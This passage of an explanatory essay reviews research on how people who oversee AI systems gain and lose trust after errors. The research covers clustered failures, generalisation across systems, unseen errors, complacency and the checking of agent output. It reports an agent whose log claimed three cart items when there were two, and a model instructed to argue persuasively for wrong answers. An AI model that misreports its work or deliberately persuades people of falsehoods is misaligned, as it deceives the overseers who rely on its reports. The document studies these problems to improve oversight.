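The most likely explanation is that people stopped paying attention to the aid's successes. Participants received no direct feedback on their performance, so they could notice the improvement only by comparing the aid's recommendations with their own judgment. Someone who had decided early that the aid was useless had little reason to keep making that comparison. The result may therefore have had more to do with people not noticing the improvement than with their being unwilling to forgive errors.

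The system's initial reliability also mattered. In a second experiment, trust rose as reliability rose from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough. If a company gives its clerks an unfinished AI and improves it later, the clerks may have already stopped reading its drafts carefully enough to notice the improvement.

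### Apologies and other repairs

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after making mistakes. They had 240 people work with a robot that responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. According to Wadley's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, none of these responses fully restored trust after three mistakes.

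A robot's response to an error could help without fully restoring trust, and full restoration might not be desirable. When a robot promises to improve and then makes the same kind of mistake again, people have new evidence about both its ability and its promises. If their trust returned to its original level each time, they would be ignoring its record.

Esterwood worries that people may not give a robot the chance to show that it has improved. The clerk might not give the AI that chance either. A broken system can apologize as easily as a repaired one, so a long series of correct letters is much better evidence of improvement than an apology. But the clerk will see that evidence only if they keep using the AI and checking its work.

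### Clustered and scattered errors

To test whether clustering itself affects trust, researchers have to hold the number of errors constant and vary only their timing. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) did this with AI agents as the overseers.

Four agents played a series of games in which they needed a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent could solve one part and pay a coin to check another. An agent that submitted a wrong password died. If no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated one at random, so checking forever was dangerous too. Three of the agents ran on the language model under test. The fourth followed a script that made it give wrong answers in certain games.

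Chen measured distrust as the share of the other agents' checks that went to the fourth agent's part of the password. The table gives this share for two Anthropic models, averaged over the games in which the fourth agent was right.

| Games in which the fourth agent failed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
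| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |

Two failures in a row at the start drew far more suspicion than failures in games 1 and 5, although the failure in game 5 was more recent. For Sonnet, a second failure made a difference only if it came right after the first. Clustering the failures changed which agent the others checked, but the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, at just over two per game.

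For Opus, however, two consecutive failures in games 4 and 5 drew less suspicion than the scattered ones. The averages exaggerate the difference because they include the three games before the late failures. But even in the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at the fourth agent when the failures came late, compared with 55% when they came early. Three good games at the start seem to have limited the loss of trust in the fourth agent.

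Two other models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reacted in the opposite way and directed more of their checks at the fourth agent when the failures followed a good start. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at that agent after the late failures and 82% after the early ones, while Gemini aimed 43% and 21%. A good record can therefore make a later failure seem either less or more alarming, depending on the overseer.

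Chen suggests that the agents remember earlier games as a short summary, in which two consecutive failures by the fourth agent, D, easily become "D is unreliable". Scattered failures are less likely to leave such a simple impression. There were only ten runs for each pattern of failures, and the clustering effect was clearest in the two Claude models. Language models are also no substitute for human participants. But if a clerk's memory works similarly, three wrong letters in one afternoon could damage an AI's reputation more than three spread over a month, even if every letter the next morning was correct.

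## How far people generalise from one error

Suppose an insurance clerk's AI makes a mistake in a letter confirming a customer's new address. If a colleague got such a simple letter wrong, few people would trust them to explain a disputed flood claim. The clerk may judge the AI the same way, and perhaps also the AI that another department uses.

### Human projection

People often judge an AI's ability by how hard a task would be for a person. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this human projection and describes it with a two-part model.

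The first part models how people judge each other, which is roughly how standardised tests score students. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a level of difficulty. More able people do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. Because able people hardly ever fail easy tasks, failing one is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Succeeding on a hard task is also stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding on an easy one.

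In the second part, the observer applies this rule to an AI but partly or wholly substitutes human difficulty for the AI's own:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI.

The number *λ* runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project human difficulty onto the AI at all, to 1, for someone who assumes exactly the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

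Suppose the clerk projects fully and thinks the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would get 99% of easy letters and 80% of hard ones right, and a weak AI 90% and 40%. At first, the clerk expects 60% of hard letters to be right. An error in an easy letter is ten times as likely from a weak AI as from a strong one, so after seeing one, the clerk puts the odds that the AI is strong at 1 to 10 and expects only 44% of hard letters to be right. An error in a hard letter would have lowered the odds only to 1 to 3 and the expected share to 50%.

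This AI gets 80% of each kind of letter right if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, so an error on either kind should count the same.

| What the clerk sees | Hard letters the clerk expects to be right | Correct expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 60% |
| An error in an easy letter | 44% | 50% |
| An error in a hard letter | 50% | 50% |
| A correct easy letter | 61% | 67% |
| A correct hard letter | 67% | 67% |

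After seeing the AI get an easy letter wrong, the clerk underestimates its accuracy on hard letters, but overestimates its accuracy on easy letters by much more. The clerk still expects the AI to get 91% of easy letters right, when the correct figure is 50%.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults online who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while people averaged 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

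The researchers then asked 222 people to predict the performance of a randomly chosen test-taker, and 911 others to predict ChatGPT's. Participants tried ten problems themselves and estimated the chance that the test-taker or ChatGPT had solved each one. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's human failure rate, predictions fell by about 6.6 points for the test-taker and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. These predictions were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

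The drop may have been smaller for ChatGPT because people thought of it much as they would of a very able student. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers showed nearly the same drop as for ChatGPT, 3.5 points. The smaller drop therefore does not necessarily mean that people project only partly.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant one success or failure on a very easy or very hard problem. Participants predicted performance on a different, hard problem before and after seeing this result. As the researchers' model predicts, ChatGPT's failures on easy problems lowered expectations more than its failures on hard ones. The difference was small, though. Their regression implies a gap of about 5 percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one, compared with about 13 between a hard success and an easy one. They suggest that people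 may also compare tasks directly, in which case a failure on an easy problem seems less relevant to a hard one. The experiment is good evidence that people use a problem's difficulty for humans to predict how an AI will perform, but weaker evidence that one failure on an easy problem greatly lowers their expectations.

ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and how hard a task is for people is sometimes a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. In METR's software tests, for example, AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so an overseer who expects AI to struggle more with tasks people find harder will be roughly right there.

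### Morgan and the black box

If people project because an AI seems human, presenting it as less humanlike should help them see its strengths and weaknesses. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

Someone who projects fully can't settle on this policy and ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing. Once they see it beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and so must beat people on easy problems too.

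For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a humanlike logo and appeared to type its answers. The other 58 read about a "black box", described without any comparison to a person. Everyone assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI and saw whether their choice had solved each one. They then decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind.

| Final decision | Morgan | Black box |
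|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only | 55% | 73% |

Using the AI for everything would yield 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. About a third of Morgan's users still used the AI for everything after 60 rounds of feedback.

The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could have made them use it less, but the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers controlled for expectations. The increase in correct decisions is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced full adoption but didn't lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so for the second sample the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

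De Visser and colleagues found that a humanlike appearance slows the loss of trust. But it may also mislead people, because it encourages them to expect human patterns of success and failure from a system that may not have them.

### A parenting chatbot's unreasonable errors

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and displays the answer that staff have approved for it. When it picks the wrong match, the parent gets a good answer to a different question.

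Some of these mistakes are easier to understand than others. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but still about car seats. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, both users had asked the same thing and parents rated both answers as equally unhelpful, but parents estimated that a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other.

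In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three useful answers followed by two mistakes. One group saw the reasonable mistakes and the other the unreasonable ones. Beliefs about Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the group who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, used it.

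Those last figures represent only about 6 and 15 people, so they are the least certain part of the result. The differences in belief and trust are more convincing. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its real accuracy can't explain why one group rated it lower. An overseer who knew of only these two mistakes might still reasonably wonder whether a system that confuses car seats with baby food has a deeper fault. But Dewey's measure of similarity differs from a person's, and it may simply have rated the two questions as similar.

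### From one answer to another question

The parents judged how well Dewey would answer parenting questions in general. People may generalise less when the next question is about something else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to form a belief about its answer to another. They call the rule people follow the human generalization function.

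Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, on subjects from mathematics to law. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs led to no revision. The researchers then trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples.

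People therefore seem to generalise within what they see as a subject, which fits Dreyfuss and Raux's idea of an ability that covers mathematics but not literature. For example, a clerk who sees the AI miscalculate a premium might start to doubt its other sums but not its grammar. The program could predict revisions from the text of the questions, so the pattern is fairly regular.

This habit causes trouble when an AI's abilities don't follow subject boundaries. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If a user gives the first model only arithmetic, it gets everything right. If the user assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. The second model is more capable, but it makes more errors in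 use because its abilities lead the user to generalise wrongly.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes mattered little, but more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse when mistakes were serious, because people became overconfident after seeing a few answers. The models are now out of date, but the same problem could arise with any model whose strengths people can't easily guess.

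### Carry-over between tasks

An overseer who uses one AI for several jobs may also carry an overall impression from one job to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three tasks with the same simulated AI. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order varied. After each round, participants learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

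For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished a task with an estimate of 40% would start the next about 12 to 17 points lower than someone who finished with 80%, before seeing the AI attempt it.

Part of this link could reflect some people's optimism about AI in every task. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' own estimates. General optimism can't easily explain that result, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks.

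Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, because the tasks are unrelated. That standard seems too strict. The same AI did all three tasks, and someone who doesn't know how it works could reasonably expect a system that is poor at grammar to be somewhat worse at planning. Whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how strongly abilities correlate across tasks in real systems, which the experiment couldn't measure because it fixed the accuracy levels in advance.

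After each outcome, participants also changed their estimates by only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require, given their own starting beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single error makes people give up on an AI.

### When the AI makes an obvious mistake

People seem most likely to lose trust in an AI abruptly when it says something they are sure is wrong. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid looked for this effect in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), with 377 participants who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw whether an AI rated the person "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. Each did this 160 times without learning the correct answers.

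The researchers counted an AI opinion as an obvious mistake in the participant's eyes if the participant had been at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant then moved by no more than 5 percentage points. They also required that the participant had revised an answer at least once before. This happened 3,122 times, in 5.2% of all rounds.

In the round after an obvious mistake, participants revised their answer only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other rounds. This gap overstates the effect of the mistake, because people who rarely revise their answers are also the most likely to ignore the AI when it contradicts them. They therefore account for most of the "obvious mistakes" and then go on rarely revising. When Kovach and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, and also controlled for the round and for how the AI's opinion related to the participant's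 first answer, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7. A gap that small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.184). A second measure, how far people moved toward the AI's opinion, still showed a statistically significant drop, but of only 0.7 points.

People usually gave some weight to an AI that contradicted them. When the AI disagreed, participants who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 lowered their estimate by 20 points on average, and those who were at least 90% sure that the person was not over 21 raised theirs by 29 points. They often took the disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves, which was sensible because the AI was right 76% of the time and their own first answers were right 62% of the time.

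These results weaken the claim that one glaring error makes people ignore an AI's next opinion, but they don't refute the evidence that trust falls sharply after a confirmed failure, because Kovach and colleagues' participants never found out that the AI was wrong. The controls also show that comparing raw figures can easily mislead. For example, if an insurer's clerks ignored the AI more often after rejecting one of its letters, that might be because sceptical clerks do both more often.

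### From one AI system to another

One system's error can also affect people's views of systems that had nothing to do with it. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung) found that people generalise more widely from an algorithm's failure than from a person's.

One experiment used a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32 after a recalculation. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations too. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar, 5.30 against 4.78, among people who worked or had trained in technology and who read about false accusations of benefit fraud.

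Longoni and colleagues argue that this happens because people think algorithms are all much alike. In another experiment, participants rated algorithms' similarity to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. How much participants knew about AI made no detectable difference.

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so people might already have expected more errors from algorithms. A further experiment makes this less likely. When participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, they rated the second algorithm at 4.64 and the second person at 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. Without this information, the ratings were 5.28 and 4.39. But the text stated outright that the algorithms would be hard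 to group together, so some participants may just have given the answer it suggested.

Participants were also less worried if the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. They rated the likelihood of errors at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm that decided alone. That confidence is justified only if the person notices the algorithm's mistakes.

Other studies have found similar effects. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They also cite Manoli and others, who found that people generalised more from one AI's harmful behaviour to all AIs than from one person's to all people.

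Longoni and colleagues think people are often wrong to generalise in this way, because government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. But many AI products now share a language model with other products, and a fault in that model can affect them all.

Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 2% chance that their own AI misstates what flood policies cover, then reads that another insurer's AI does. If the two products run on the same model, and there is an 80% chance that the fault lies in the model and so affects both, the clerk's estimate should rise to about 80%. If the products have nothing in common, it should stay at 2%. If the clerk thinks there is a 30% chance that they share a model, it should rise to about 26%.

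The kind of error matters too. If the other insurer's AI quoted an old price from that company's own database, the clerk has no reason to worry, even if both products use the same model. If the other AI misread the wording of a standard policy, the clerk should test their own AI on the same wording.

Product names are a poor guide to how far an error generalises, because two chatbots with different names can run on the same model, and one chatbot can switch models overnight. After a switch, the clerk may learn more about the chatbot from another company's error with the new model than from months of letters written by the old one.

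### Blaming the wrong AI

When several AIs contribute to one result, an overseer may lose trust in one that did nothing wrong. This mistake is easier to make when the result arrives long after the decisions that caused it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval game. Each of 26 players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Everyone played six games, each lasting up to seven minutes and ending with a score.

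The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence AI tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. Yet after a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack, although the timing of the attack mattered less. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and with it the wrong AI.

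The main analysis included only players whose defence stayed the same, so it could only detect changes in attack. A second analysis that allowed moderate changes in defence showed the same pattern. But the researchers inferred blame from how people played, and there are other reasons to delay an attack. Both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who thought the defence had been too weak might have delayed the attack to keep some in reserve. The study also had only 26 players, and it is better evidence that people correct the wrong thing after delayed feedback than that they distrust the wrong AI.

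The clerk could face the same problem if one AI extracted the details of a claim and another wrote the letter. When a customer complains three weeks later about a wrong payment, the clerk sees the mistake in the letter and may blame the AI that wrote it. But that AI may have correctly copied the figure from a faulty extract, and the clerk can't check this unless the company kept the extract.

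## Over-trust when errors go unseen

The clerk will probably count a letter with a wrong payment as a success for the AI until a customer complains. An overseer can learn only from errors that somebody notices, so the AI usually looks more reliable than it is.

Suppose the AI gets 5% of letters wrong and the clerk catches 40% of those errors. The clerk then finds an error in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of letters. In a batch of a hundred letters, the chance that the clerk finds no errors is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, but the chance that there are none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. More than 95% of the batches in which the clerk finds no errors therefore contain at least one, and the average is about three.

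Missed errors also loosen the 3/*n* bound. A hundred letters without a visible error limit the rate of *caught* errors to about 3%. To bound the rate of all errors, the clerk has to divide by the share of errors they catch, which few clerks know. If they catch 40%, the bound rises to about 7.5%.

Runs of errors also become harder to see. The clerk catches all three errors in a run only 6% of the time (0.40³) and misses all three 22% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, the clerk catches one or two, so a run that might reveal a breakdown looks like ordinary mistakes.

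### Learning about an AI without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn about an AI with and without ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the AI on whether its output was correct.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was a language model in the first three experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched answers.

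In the first experiment, 123 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 participants got no such feedback. Both experiments ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The model had to argue for a wrong answer against someone who was, on average, 95% sure of the right one.

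| Last question | Feedback | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

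With feedback, people were much more likely to follow the model that had been right than the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the model's influence. The rates were 48% for the model that had been wrong and 38% for the one that had been right, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

Even feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% of participants accepted the model's answer to the fifth question, even though they had just learned that all four of its previous answers were wrong.

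The third experiment also suggests that feedback can do harm. After feedback confirmed that the model had been right four times, 67% of people gave up a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% of those who had talked to the same model without feedback. People who have good reason to trust an AI may be especially vulnerable to its first error.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback were fairly good at resisting false claims. When the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They often doubted what the model told them without coming to distrust the model itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they count such a disagreement against the adviser. For example, a clerk might correct a doubtful sentence in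 a letter the AI drafted, never find out whether the correction was right, and think no worse of the AI.

People may turn away from an AI when its errors are confirmed and keep following it when they go unconfirmed. This may help reconcile over-trust with algorithm aversion, since participants in the airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues saw the model's errors directly.

Feedback that an answer was wrong also doesn't explain why it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the model that was always wrong rated it about equally likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). It had been instructed to mislead them. An overseer who can't tell the two apart won't know whether to expect the errors to continue when the AI's instructions change.

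These results come from advisers that were trying to persuade. An AI that makes a mistake by accident may defend it less skilfully, or withdraw it when someone objects. Participants also had only five short conversations. They earned nothing for correct answers, so people with more at stake might be more careful.

### High trust from the first conversation

In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from another person and others from GPT-5, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person.

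Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than gain it. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but a good record can also increase trust. When they compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, its success rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after four correct answers. They had not originally planned this comparison, and the gain was less certain in another version of the analysis.

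The high starting point also may not come from a belief about AI. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or a model, although 94% of those advised by the model guessed correctly. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics much more often. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, but this belief made no detectable difference to how often they followed the advice.

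The third experiment supports this. Some participants saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. On the last question, the hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. If the AI label were enough to win people's trust, the hints should have done better. A fluent explanation seems to persuade people more than the label does. This is a problem for an overseer because a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

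A good record helped the model more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of participants followed a model that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that people see a model as more consistent than a person, so its past answers seem a better guide to its next one. But human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, so poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of having been right.

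### How a good record reduces checking

Even a careful overseer may look less closely after many correct outputs. Researchers who studied pilots and other operators called this automation complacency. In the classic experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one.

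The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures. When monitoring was the only task, both groups noticed failures very efficiently.

The constant group in the experiment included people whose system was consistently poor. An unchanging record may therefore reduce attention even when it isn't a good one, although the experiment is often cited as a warning about highly reliable machines. The result also suggests that complacency depends on having something else to do. A clerk who only reviews letters may stay more alert than one who also answers the telephone, though both experiments in the paper lasted less than a working week.

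Rare errors are also hard to find because people tend to stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

If the same happens with letters, an AI's improvement will look larger than it is. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 40% to 20% because errors have become rare. The clerk used to catch two errors in every hundred letters and now catches one in every five hundred, which looks like a tenfold improvement although the AI has improved only fivefold. Customers are still better off, since they receive 0.8 wrong letters per hundred instead of three, but the clerk's impression of the AI has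 become less accurate.

People can also deliberately choose to check less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

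Such a choice can be wrong if the clerk misjudges the error rate. Suppose checking a letter takes one minute and catches 40% of errors, and each missed error takes two hours to fix. If the error rate is 5%, checking a letter saves an average of 0.05 × 0.40 × 120 = 2.4 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If the clerk believes the rate is 0.8%, the expected saving is only about 0.4 minutes, and it seems sensible to stop checking. The clerk will then catch no errors and have no reason to reconsider.

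### Checking the work of language models and agents

The assumption that a person catches 40% of errors is plausible. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python work on six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained an error that made an automatic test fail. In the other two, the code passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants found and fixed these silent errors in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

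The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions. Yet in 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the error and rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed an error as when they had fixed it.

Time spent was a more useful sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People also rated their own checking as more thorough when they succeeded. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

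Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the two halves, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. The improvement would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that people need feedback, but every participant saw the results, so practice could also explain it.

Passing tests can also give professional developers false confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers have trouble reviewing code written by agents, and that some respond by treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Tests written for known problems can't guarantee that.

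An agent's own account of its work is even weaker evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. On a harder task, comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

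The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. Participants often defended wrong answers by pointing out that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The samples were tiny, but the results give some reason to doubt that showing more of an agent's work is enough to make overseers less trusting.

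People sometimes leave an error in place because fixing it is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A clerk who must fill in a form to reject a letter might report fewer errors than one who can reject it with a click, even if both use the same AI.

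### Does understanding the AI help people catch its errors?

A person with a better mental model should know where to look for errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including that a language model produced the suggestions and the software filtered them before displaying five.

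Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which put a spelling or grammatical error into two of every five suggestions. The researchers expected people who knew how the assistant worked to accept fewer of the flawed suggestions and write letters with fewer errors.

Instead, letters from the group that had seen the longer video needed more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly (standardised difference 0.67). This group also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They found the assistant somewhat easier to use, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or how relevant and clear their letters were.

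Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. The mention of filtering might have contributed, since people could have assumed the software had already removed bad suggestions.

This result could have other explanations. Only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, and Grammarly also counted the mistakes that people made themselves. The researchers found no sign that native language explained how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but 48 participants were too few to rule it out. The longer video may also have tired people, since those who watched it did worse on a simple question about whether the assistant used AI.

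In interviews, participants in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. The experiment is therefore partly about errors that people saw but didn't fix, and their failure to fix them may depend more on time pressure than on mental models. The experiment also compared people who knew more about a tool with people who knew less about it, so it can't show whether people who see an AI as an agent miss more errors than those who see it as a tool or a random process.

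Chen and colleagues' videos come closer to that comparison. Viewers of the machine video were slightly warier of self-contradictory answers. An explanation may help more when it prepares people for a particular kind of failure than when it mainly shows that the system is sophisticated.

### From over-trust to sudden distrust

Unseen errors can lead people both to trust an AI too much and to abandon it after one error. Suppose the clerk starts with an estimated error rate of 5% and gives that estimate about as much weight as a record of one error in twenty letters. The clerk then reviews a hundred letters that all look clean. The estimate falls to 1/120, or 0.8%, while the AI still gets 5% of letters wrong.

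A customer then reports an error. If the clerk thinks there was a 1% chance that the AI had just developed a fault that makes 40% of its letters wrong, the error raises that chance to 33%. A clerk who knew the real 5% error rate would raise it only to the 7.5% calculated earlier. The first clerk trusted the AI too much for a hundred letters and then became too suspicious, because he or she had counted the missed errors as successes.

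More careful checking can then make the AI seem to be getting worse. If the alarmed clerk starts to catch 80% of errors instead of 40%, the errors caught rise from two to four per hundred letters, even though the AI's error rate has not changed.

This explanation holds only if the clerk believes that the AI can break. If the clerk assumes a fixed error rate and is estimating it, one error raises the estimate only from 0.8% to 1.7%, because the long error-free record limits the increase. People with a perfect automation schema, who take any error as a sign that a machine is broken, should be the most likely to go from trusting the AI too much to trusting it too little.

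Some evidence for such a swing comes from Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. Their 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They made each prediction alone, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Some learned what the couple had decided before they moved on. The researchers measured trust by the weight people gave to the AI's advice:

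weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction).

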